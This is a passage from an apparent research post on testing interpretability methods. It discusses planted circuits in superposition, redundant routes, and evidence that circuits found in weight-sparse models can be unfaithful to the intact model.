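$$\sqrt{\frac{(z-1)\,d}{D}}\ \text{ for }\ell=1,\qquad \sqrt{\frac{(\ell-1)\,z\,T\,d^2}{D^2}}\ \text{ for }\ell\ge2$$

From the second layer on, the error grows with the total number of circuits, including inactive ones. Active circuits leak into inactive circuits, whose weights then carry the leak back as noise. With one active circuit, the error in the first layer is zero. A one-layer test would therefore miss the main difficulty.

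*Rotations in Superposition* tests this design by hand-coding 557 circuits, each four neurons wide, into a network 1,000 neurons wide. The formula gives an error of about 0.09 in the second layer. Each active circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector five times. With one circuit active, all 557 circuits do better than guessing the average answer for the first two rotations. With three active at once, at least one circuit fails on the first rotation. As the errors grow, they switch on neurons that should be off, which adds more errors.

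One of the post's authors commented that the predictions work well only while $T(d/D)^2$ is below about 0.004. For circuits four neurons wide in a network of width 1,000, that limit allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing neurons. If the limit stayed the same at a width of 10,000, the network could hold 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as would fit without sharing. A good test model of this kind may therefore have to be much wider than 1,000. Error correction might also help. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs layers that remove accumulated errors, so that deep networks can emulate circuits wider than themselves.

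These networks have known circuits and realistic interference, but no attention heads or residual stream, so they cannot test Q-, K- or V-composition. Their circuits also do not use one another's results. A full test would need to add attention heads, a residual stream, and circuits that use one another's results.

A method succeeds on crowded models if it reports the planted connections and omits those that exist only because directions overlap. We should score it at several levels of compression, starting with none, to find the level at which it begins to fail. Testing it on random networks with the same amount of overlap but no planted circuit would show how many false connections it reports.

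Superposition across layers needs its own pair of models. Suppose an earlier component writes a signal $s$, and layers 5 and 6 add $s$ and $0.5s$ to a new feature. Layer 6 computes $0.5s$ from the original signal in the first model and from layer 5's output in the second. Each layer writes the same vector in both models on every normal input, but path patching from layer 5 to layer 6, which Lange and colleagues recommend, has an effect only in the second model. A method should identify one feature built by two layers in the first model and a chain of two steps in the second.

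### Redundant routes

To test for redundancy, we have to remove routes together as well as separately. Let $E(1)$ and $E(2)$ be the falls in the output when we remove each route alone, and $E(1,2)$ the fall when we remove both. Their interaction is

$$I=E(1,2)-E(1)-E(2)$$

If the two routes together are responsible for an output of 3, the three simplest cases are:

| How the routes work | $E(1)$ | $E(2)$ | $E(1,2)$ | $I$ |
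|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Each adds half | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

A method succeeds if it finds both routes and predicts all three effects. The control is a third route that carries the same information but never affects the output, whatever else we remove. We also need to remove unrelated routes whose loss does similar damage, as Gong and colleagues did in their study of self-repair.

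A test that requires naming the one route responsible for a prediction will sometimes have no correct answer, because several routes can produce the prediction together. In the "ACETYLCHOLIN" example from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the direct route to the output gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention route to "ely" and the MLP route to "ATION". The model predicts the correct "E" because all three routes give it a fairly high score.

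Combining similar routes can also hide a difference between them. When Gao and colleagues simplified a circuit that counts brackets, they removed a few components that seemed redundant and scaled up others to compensate. They think this was harmless but warn that it can hide superposition. A test should therefore include two routes that agree on most inputs and differ on a few, and penalize methods that merge them.

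### Small circuits that mislead

The weight-sparse models are valuable because training, rather than a programmer, created their circuits. To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues search for the smallest set of nodes that performs a task well, with all other nodes fixed at their average values. At the same task loss, these circuits are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. Removing a circuit's nodes from the intact model badly damages performance, so the nodes are also necessary.

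However, a small set of necessary nodes can still give a misleading explanation. Drori (2026), in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories and mostly reproduced the difference in circuit size. He then used the same search on a meaningless task the model had never learned, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search still built a circuit of about 30 nodes that achieved over 95 percent accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes, so circuit size did carry some information.

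Drori also compared the circuits with the intact model. In one circuit, a head that attends to the name in the intact model attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value channels were active almost only on names. Some nodes also changed roles. For example, one distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the intact model.

New prompts exposed further errors. Drori searched for circuits that choose the pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence, using only examples in which one person was male and the other female. A circuit could pass by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender, which fails when both people have the same gender. The intact model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender prompts. Of 100 searches, 77 found circuits that met the required loss, but many of those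 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

This is strong evidence against judging circuits by size and task loss alone, but weaker evidence against Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero while they set them to their average values. He thinks using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though larger ones. He also stresses that his results concern the search for circuits, not weight-sparse training. Part of the problem came from layer normalisation, which amplified the few signals left in a circuit. Fixing the normalisation factors at their original values made circuits much larger but improved the results on same-gender prompts in only one of two models.

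One reader suggested testing circuits the way parameter decomposition does, by removing random or deliberately damaging combinations of the unneeded nodes. A circuit that works only because certain missing signals cancel should then fail. The reader added that the test must remove the same nodes for every example in a batch. Otherwise, an adversary choosing which nodes to remove could exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit.

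### Do planted circuits resemble learned ones?

The main objection to all planted tests is that trained models may solve problems differently. The compressed sorting model gives this some support, since training changed an encoding even though only one projection could vary. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that theoretical constructions of computation in superposition generally rely on sparse weights, but describes dense circuits in a toy model. *Rotations in Superposition* also doubts that language models contain anywhere near as many independent circuits as the theory allows. Facts with the same answer, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France, might share one mechanism for producing "Paris".

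Lindner and colleagues therefore regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement. We agree, because a method that cannot separate the straight and crossed networks gives us no basis for claiming a path through a shared component in GPT-2. But a method that learns features from natural text might fail on a compiled model only because the model's inputs are so artificial. We would trust a ranking of methods more if it held across compiled, compressed and weight-sparse models.

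Weight-sparse models only partly answer the objection, because their training favours unusually simple connections. Gao says in *The Difference between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity* that weight sparsity guarantees sparse interactions without interference weights. This makes circuits easier to read, but it removes one of the main difficulties a test should contain. Gao and colleagues have begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between their activations. A path found in the sparse model could suggest an intervention to try in the ordinary one, though the results are preliminary.

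Some checks do not require a known circuit. Drori's comparisons can show that a component behaves differently in a circuit than in the intact model. We can also use an explanation to predict behaviour on new inputs. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all earlier tokens. One opening bracket among 5 tokens gives 0.2, but two among 20 give only 0.1, so a long nested list should look less nested than a short flat one. The intact model fails on long lists, as this explanation predicts. Ordinary models of similar ability also fail, which suggests they may use a similar average.

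Such checks can refute an explanation, but they cannot show that it includes every route. We could get partial ground truth by adding a small circuit with known connections to a trained model and testing whether a method finds it among the learned circuits. We could also add the straight circuit to one copy of the model and the crossed circuit to another, then check whether the reported paths change accordingly. This proposal is untested. The added circuit would be artificial, but the signals around it would come from a model trained on real text.
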